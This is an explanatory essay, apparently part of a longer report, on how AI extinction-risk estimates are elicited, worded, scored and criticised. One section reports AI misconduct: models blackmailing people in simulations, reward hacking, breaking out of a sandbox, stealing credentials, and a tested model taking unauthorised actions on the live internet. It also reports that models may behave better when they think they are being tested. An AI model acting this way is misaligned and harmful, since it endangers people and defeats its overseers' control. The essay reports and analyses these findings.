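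In a newer and larger survey, Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI professionals what one thing most worried them about AI. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3% named existential risk. The headline overstates this result, which need not contradict the findings above. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well be more worried about fake news or lost jobs, which seem almost certain, and so would not appear among the 3%. The survey does show that extinction is rarely researchers' first worry when nobody has mentioned it. That gives some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises AI Impacts for how it frames its question.

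### How the outcome is worded

As a group, AI researchers gave inconsistent answers to two of the three versions of the question. The median probability that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 19.4%. For extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The first outcome is one way for the second to happen, so it cannot be more probable. No individual contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher only one version. But a single person who gave both medians would fail the betting test for consistency. The most likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" bring a particular story to mind, and a story seems more probable when people can picture it.

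Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question made surprisingly little difference. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Perhaps most respondents expect any such disaster to come within a century. They may also have paid more attention to the word "extinction" than to the date.

Estimates depend heavily on what forecasters are asked to assume. After the tournament, its organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. Changing the question, rather than anyone's views, therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups from about ninefold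 to little more than twofold.

LEAP's panellists also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The same wave of the panel can therefore supply a high or a low number for "AI catastrophe", depending on how severe an event the term covers. Superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks, but they doubt that such events will grow into the death of everyone.

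Reports sometimes word a question differently from the questionnaire. For an earlier LEAP report, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best matched reality. The report presented their answer, 23%, as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. But someone certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text in November 2025 after a reader objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

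### Percentages, odds and averages

The largest effect of format comes from the organisers' survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside the tournament. When respondents answered in percentages, their median was 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of each disaster.

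The median estimate was 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, by a factor of 600,000.

The organisers changed both the answer format, from percentages to odds, and the list of examples, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. People who answer in percentages tend to stay between 1 and 99, and many who want to say "possible but very unlikely" will write 1% or 2%. The list of examples also invites people to compare the risk with lightning. An experiment could separate the two effects by writing the lightning example as 0.0003%, or by offering odds with only everyday examples.

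Most of these people had probably never thought about the probability before and made up a number on the spot with whatever help the question gave them, so neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% is good evidence of what the public believes. It matters more whether experts and superforecasters do the same, but the experiment did not include them. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and mathematical training might protect their respondents, and superforecasters work with small probabilities all the time. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If the odds format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 600, a thousand times less than it lowered the public's, their 3% would become 0.005%.

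The format of a question also affects AI researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions differ in some details, but hardly enough to explain a 69-year gap. The researchers also found that people who named a year for a 50% chance of the first milestone put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

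The estimate also depends on which average is used. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a mean estimate of 26% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is high because a minority gave very high figures. Rethink Priorities describes earlier research on the same subject in which the median was about 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. The AI authors' answers are skewed in the same way, so their median is 5% but their mean is about 16%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is a better guide for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, although a few extreme answers can dominate it.

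### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

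They adapted their question from the AI authors' survey, but told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change, since 54 people kept the same answer, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

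Newcomers changed their answers most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one, and their mean rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. This group is too small to show that experts found the case weak, but the result suggests that people who already knew the arguments had little left to learn from an hour's discussion.

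These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So the median of 70% is almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The lowest answer range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million could not say so. The calculation treated that range as 2.5%, several times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

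The result is useful because it shows how far an hour can move the estimates of people who are new to the question. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered their estimates, but nobody ran that experiment. Survey answers from people who have rarely thought about AI risk may depend heavily on what they last heard.

### Two months of argument

People who had thought about the subject for longer were very hard to persuade. The tournament gave participants four months and offered money for persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not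 for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The overestimate is good evidence of a blind spot. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

Some participants blamed the format instead. They had argued in written comment threads, mostly under anonymous usernames, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. If the format was the main obstacle, a smaller group with more time and live conversations should have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, whom it found through the effective altruism movement and the project's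 funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

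Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in every relevant respect
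- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced system
- how well society would respond to the danger

These reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals when humans arrived, the same reference class that produces the highest prior in Freitas-Groff's list. Concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

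The researchers asked both groups to look for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One of their illustrations shows why even an informative question does so little. A sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning event would go up to 3.37% if it happened and down to 0.41% if it did not. The event would more than triple the sceptic's estimate, but the rise of 2.37 percentage points is small compared with a gap of 22.7.

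The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction through AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that at least one of these would happen was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

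This agreement is real but easy to overstate. A 30% chance over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century if the risk is constant, which is almost 30 times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, or to take a form that leaves many people alive, or both. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. So the two sides disagree partly about timing, which matters to anyone setting policy for the next 20 years.

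Even the sceptics thought the risk was large enough to matter. One wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity were both "too damn high". When the tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

### Checking the forecasters against events

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The largest errors were on questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

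| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts may have been closer partly because they expect technology in general to move fast, since they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon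 dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the educated public. But the typical expert or superforecaster did not beat a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that the group could beat the trend rule.

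The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The organisers had hoped that short-range results would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but the results gave readers little reason to favour either high or low estimates.

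This result removes the most obvious reason for choosing one group over the other, but it does not show that the two skills are unrelated. There were only 38 questions, and many concerned topics such as hydrogen prices, which have little to do with whether AI would kill everyone.

### What this means for trusting either group

The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it rains on about 70% of them. Checking calibration requires many forecasts of similar probability, which makes it impractical for very small probabilities. A forecaster would have to make thousands of separate forecasts at 0.1% before anyone could tell whether the events happened once in a thousand times or once in two hundred. Superforecasters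 earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions over periods of up to about two years, with probabilities far above 0.0001%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament began that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes too slowly.

The organisers tried to get round the delay by rewarding people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. Hadshar cautions, with good reason, that the superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their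 scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than an ability to predict the future. The top fifth of experts also contained only five people.

The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so their estimate of extinction risk may be out of date. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, which is several times their original estimate but still below the experts' original 3%. Their estimate might need to rise further if such systems arrive by 2030, because LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what advanced AI would do and whether anyone could survive it, which the tournament's resolved questions did not test.

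The experts know more about AI, and their forecasts of its progress were less wrong. But they don't necessarily know more about how governments would respond to an emergency or whether people on remote islands would survive one, and those who volunteered were more worried than average to begin with. A reader has no good reason to treat either group's median as the true probability. Averaging the two wouldn't solve this, because the result would depend on how many people the organisers happened to recruit from each group. A fair report would give 0.38% and 3% side by side, along with the question, the year and who answered.

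More of the tournament's questions will come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answers will show who understood the pace of AI better, but a correct forecast about the arrival of such systems would not settle whether they would kill anyone.

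## Judging whether an estimate rests on evidence or intuition

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the estimate was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low.

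The BBC's *Newsnight* then asked Geoffrey Hinton about the figure. He answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Axios reported that a month earlier he had told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

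These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it isn't obvious how anyone can rule out 1%. Hinton explained the number differently in an October interview with *The Guardian*, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said he meant it to convey that something extremely serious could happen, not as a prediction. He is right that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning, but a passenger would normally assume that somebody had tested the car. If the mechanic had only guessed, the passenger might still stay out, but would want to know what the mechanic had seen.

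In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, gives a 0% chance that the world ends by 2030 and calls the warnings "not grounded in science". Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes his reply to Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton would probably agree, since he called the figure more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. But Huang showed no calculation for 0% either. His estimate also covers a shorter period than Hubinger's, which runs to 2036. Someone who expects dangerous systems in the early 2030s could accept both a 10% risk over the decade and almost no risk by 2030.

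Both sides have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and Axios notes that some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. A motive like this is a reason to ask for the evidence behind a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

### What would justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against using such figures. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on earth within ten years, they say, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence behind AI forecasts because most probabilities we meet come from an established method, so we assume that any percentage does. In their view, a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic with past cases,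 a tested theory or a record of success on similar questions, and none of these exists for AI extinction.

Past cases are a better guide to some questions than others. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough to set a premium. Choosing a comparison is harder for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much harder still. They argue that extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, but the thousandfold spread among Freitas-Groff's reference classes supports their general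 point.

A theory can supply a probability without past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, so only the jewel's location is left to chance. Real examples are rare. Asteroid risk is one, because scientists can combine physics with the record of past impacts, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to use guesses about the brain's computing power to predict how much human-level AI will need. Even if those guesses were right, they would have no bearing on loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises form a clear argument, but they aren't a tested theory, because every probability in them is a judgement.

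The remaining possible basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we would not believe a brilliant election forecaster who said aliens would land next year, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious bearing on aliens.

### Why a good record can hide a bad estimate

Low probabilities cause a separate problem. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of everything they forecast. F reports it exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates the risk of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. F is clearly the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long it would take to notice.

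Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge uses the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Only 1% of events fall below G's floor. On those events F's expected advantage is also tiny, on the order of 0.01 points, so F's average lead over all events is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck moves individual scores by about 0.3 points. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so if $\epsilon$ is G's floor, the judge needs something like

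$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = \frac{1}{0.01^4} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

forecasts to be fairly sure of telling the two apart. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the power is six instead of four and the number is a trillion.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this incentive inflates estimates of AI risk. They suspect that estimates are also too high because people who think AI is world-changing tend to go into the field, and because some people use a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause.

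The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that the published estimates are too high, because it applies to tiny risks and whether AI extinction is one of them is disputed. If the true figure were 10%, a record of ordinary 10% forecasts would be quite easy to check. The remaining difficulty would be that AI extinction is unlike the events in that record. The infinite penalty is also a weak incentive here, since nobody would be left to apply it after an extinction.

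People can also overestimate a risk without any incentive to exaggerate, simply because they know little about it. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. The same may happen at AI companies, where, according to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger's post doesn't explain how much of the 10% comes from reasons to expect extinction and how much from uncertainty.

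### Falsifiability and the charge of guesswork

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can disprove the extinction claims. In the story carried by Scripps News, Khlaaf argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Any appeal to methods of killing that people can't imagine fails this test.

Hubinger's claim has a deadline, but that does little to help test it. If people are still alive in September 2036, anyone who said that AI would certainly have killed them by then will have been wrong. But someone who gave extinction a 10% chance expected survival with 90% probability, and a sceptic who gave it 0.1% expected survival with 99.9% probability. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by 99.9 to 90, or about 1.11 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If AI does kill everyone, nobody will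 be left to record that Hubinger was right, or that Huang's 0%, which only extinction could refute, was wrong.

A single event can't disprove a probability between 0% and 100%, so Khlaaf's test would also exclude an ordinary weather forecast. Weather forecasters can at least show how well calibrated their past forecasts have been. Nobody can do that for extinction, so it is reasonable to ask instead for predictions about the steps that would lead to it, such as whether AI systems resist correction, whether monitoring catches those that do, and how quickly people respond.

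In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and complains that readers have to trust an expert's reputation instead of a method. Shendruk also rejects the usual remedy of combining many people's estimates, because that turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

This is a fair description of Hubinger's post. Hubinger published a number without a calculation, and Hinton admits to doing the same. But experts easily outperformed the educated public in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, so Shendruk goes too far in writing that studies show expert guesses to be no better than anyone else's. Combining estimates also improved accuracy in that tournament. This works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel, but it doesn't help when everyone has read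 the same arguments and makes the same mistake. Nobody can tell which of these is happening with estimates of extinction risk.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A minister who declines to restrict a new AI model because the danger is speculative has treated that danger as small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice is open to this reply. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk, and to prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a government should also ask whether its policies would be good on balance if the risk turned out to be high.

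The reader is right, because saying that a policy increases a risk means comparing two probabilities, and the comparison needs the same kind of support as the probabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related objection by saying that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, so they have to justify their estimates. This is a reasonable rule for a legislature, but it only determines who has to persuade whom, and doesn't change how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk of death on everybody without asking could also argue that the burden belongs to the companies.

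"Negligible" might mean one in a thousand to one person and one in a billion to another, but replacing the word with a number can add less clarity than expected. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist on AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. They describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears.

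Numbers are more useful for checking whether someone's opinions fit together. Let $X$ be extinction and $E$ some warning event. Extinction after the warning is only one of the ways that extinction could happen, so

$$P(X) \geq P(E) \times P(X \mid E).$$

Suppose a sceptic gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance, and a 1% chance that AI systems escape their developers' control and cause a national blackout. The sceptic also says that extinction would look about 1% likely after such a blackout. Together, the two 1% estimates imply at least a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, a hundred times the sceptic's original figure. This inconsistency would be hard to notice if the estimates were not stated as numbers. To resolve it, the sceptic has to raise the original estimate, lower the estimate for the blackout or accept that extinction would be less than 1% likely after a blackout.

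A confident low estimate also needs evidence, though that evidence can be ordinary experience. Titotal points out that nobody could calculate the chance that Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel, yet everybody knows it is extremely small. We know this because we have seen a great many people walk about without dying that way. Sceptics of AI extinction risk can offer some evidence too, such as the difficulty of reaching scattered survivors or the long history of failed predictions of the end of the world. This evidence might justify a low estimate but not 0%, and it is much weaker than our experience of banana peels because nobody has lived alongside machines smarter than people.

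Much of the critique still holds. Nobody can show that 10% is a better estimate than 3% or 20%, and no forecaster's track record can validate an estimate of extinction risk. A government that wants to impose large costs also needs reasons it can explain to the people who will bear them, and a personal estimate doesn't provide those reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting for clearer and less remote questions, such as AI's effect on jobs, and they want forecasters to publish their reasoning. But their critique doesn't support the view that the risk is low, because a low estimate would need its own justification.

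Another reader of their essay found a difficulty that both sides tend to miss, which is whether an estimate should count efforts to prevent the disaster. Astronomers can work out the chance that a large asteroid hits the earth if nobody intervenes. If they included the chance of deflecting it, the figure might fall almost to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. AI has no such natural baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Hubinger's 10% could mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after everything that people will do to prevent a disaster, and the first could be high even if the second is low.

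### What tests of present models add

Experiments can provide evidence about the early steps towards extinction. Anthropic's researchers have seen models blackmail people in simulated offices. Financial Express describes a model that learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward system, the part of training that scores its behaviour. In later tests it broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task.

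Some misconduct has happened outside simulations. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* mentions an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its cybersecurity skills. The institute published a study of the incident in October 2026. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

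The study shows that a system can understand what people want and still act against it. This supports one step in the argument that AI could cause extinction, namely that a capable system may do harm nobody asked for even when it can recognise the harm. Before such tests, a sceptic could reasonably have said that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people want and act accordingly.

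The incident does not establish the later steps in the chain. It doesn't show that the model had the goal of keeping power, could have survived an attempt to shut it down, or could have killed anyone. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and tested it without its usual cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that present systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but this improvement is hard to interpret because they also said more often that they were being tested, and may have attacked less for that reason.

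How far a test like this should move an estimate depends on how surprising the result would be if AI were going to stay under control. Suppose a rater gives a 10% chance that advanced AI will one day escape control, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that present models would have a 90% chance of misbehaving in tests if control is going to fail, and a 60% chance if engineers are going to fix the problem. Misconduct is then one and a half times as likely if control is going to fail, so seeing it raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. If the 60% were instead 10%, the odds would rise ninefold and the probability would be 50%. People who see the incident as an ordinary bug are assuming a figure near 60%, while people who find it shocking are assuming one near 10%, and the experiment can't establish which figure is right.

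Other measurements leave a similar gap. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) mentions a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That percentage was measured, but nobody knows how far leaders would defer to such advice, or whether a simulation based on the Cold War resembles a crisis among today's nuclear powers.

### Separating belief, plausibility and ignorance

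Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the problem is asking for a probability at all. Probabilities describe randomness well, but most of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

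Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. There are several sensible ways to estimate the chance that the next roll will show a star. You know of one star on six sides, so the evidence supports a star at 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls *belief*. Only two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, or 67%. You might also put the *probability* at 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Belief and plausibility differ by 50 percentage points because you haven't seen half of the die.

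Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet, $[C, N, I]$, where $C$ is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, $N$ is certainty that it will not, and $I$ is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is $C$, plausibility is $C + I$, and probability is

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the formula gives 1/3, as before. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement* study gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Lohn shows that people with very different states of knowledge could arrive at that number.

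| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and has found three times as much reason to expect safety as to expect catastrophe. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence, though what little there is divides in the same proportion. More research could hardly change the first expert's estimate, but it could move the second expert's to almost any value. If both experts report only "25%", a minister can't tell which estimate is backed by evidence.

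The sceptics in the same study gave a probability of about 0.1%, 250 times lower. Lohn shows that the two groups could in theory have had the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both had a belief of 0.05%, and the whole disagreement was about how much evidence there is *against* a catastrophe. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' different starting points suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence *for* a catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

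Whenever an expert gives a probability, Lohn recommends asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer in words, and such answers would have made Hubinger's post and Huang's interview much more informative.

The numerical version has serious limits. We can count the sides of a die we haven't seen because we know it has six, but we know of no such total for the question of AI extinction. The 0.996 in an expert's triplet would therefore be a guess about how much the expert doesn't know. Lohn accepts that these figures, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities.

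The formula for probability ignores $I$, so it also makes the strong assumption that the unseen evidence would divide like the evidence already seen. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead would give the die a 42% chance of showing a star and turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of about 50%. With the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], which describes an expert who has some reason to expect catastrophe and none to rule it out, the formula gives 100%. With complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. People who say that nobody can justify a number for AI extinction may consider that result appropriate.

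Combining experts' opinions requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts contradict each other on 29% of the total. Yager's rule, a standard method, counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule, another standard method, removes the contradiction and rescales the remainder, so both figures are 4.2%. The combined belief can therefore range from 3% to 32% on the same evidence, depending on how the analyst interprets the rest of each opinion and handles contradiction. AI experts have also mostly read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent.

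Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Lohn suggests that high plausibility figures might motivate stronger policies, but a disaster that nobody has studied will have a plausibility near 100% because nobody has looked for evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's alien landing might also have a high plausibility. A high figure is a good reason to fund research into a danger, but it is weak grounds for ranking that danger above others.

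### Questions to put to an estimate

These questions apply to Huang's 0% as much as to Hubinger's 10%:

- What did the person actually say, and about what period? Shendruk's article turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which makes the claim far more extreme.
- Which steps in the reasoning has anyone measured, and which are judgement?
- What does the figure assume that companies and governments will do about the danger?
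- How strong is the evidence for the outcome and, as a separate matter, the evidence against it?
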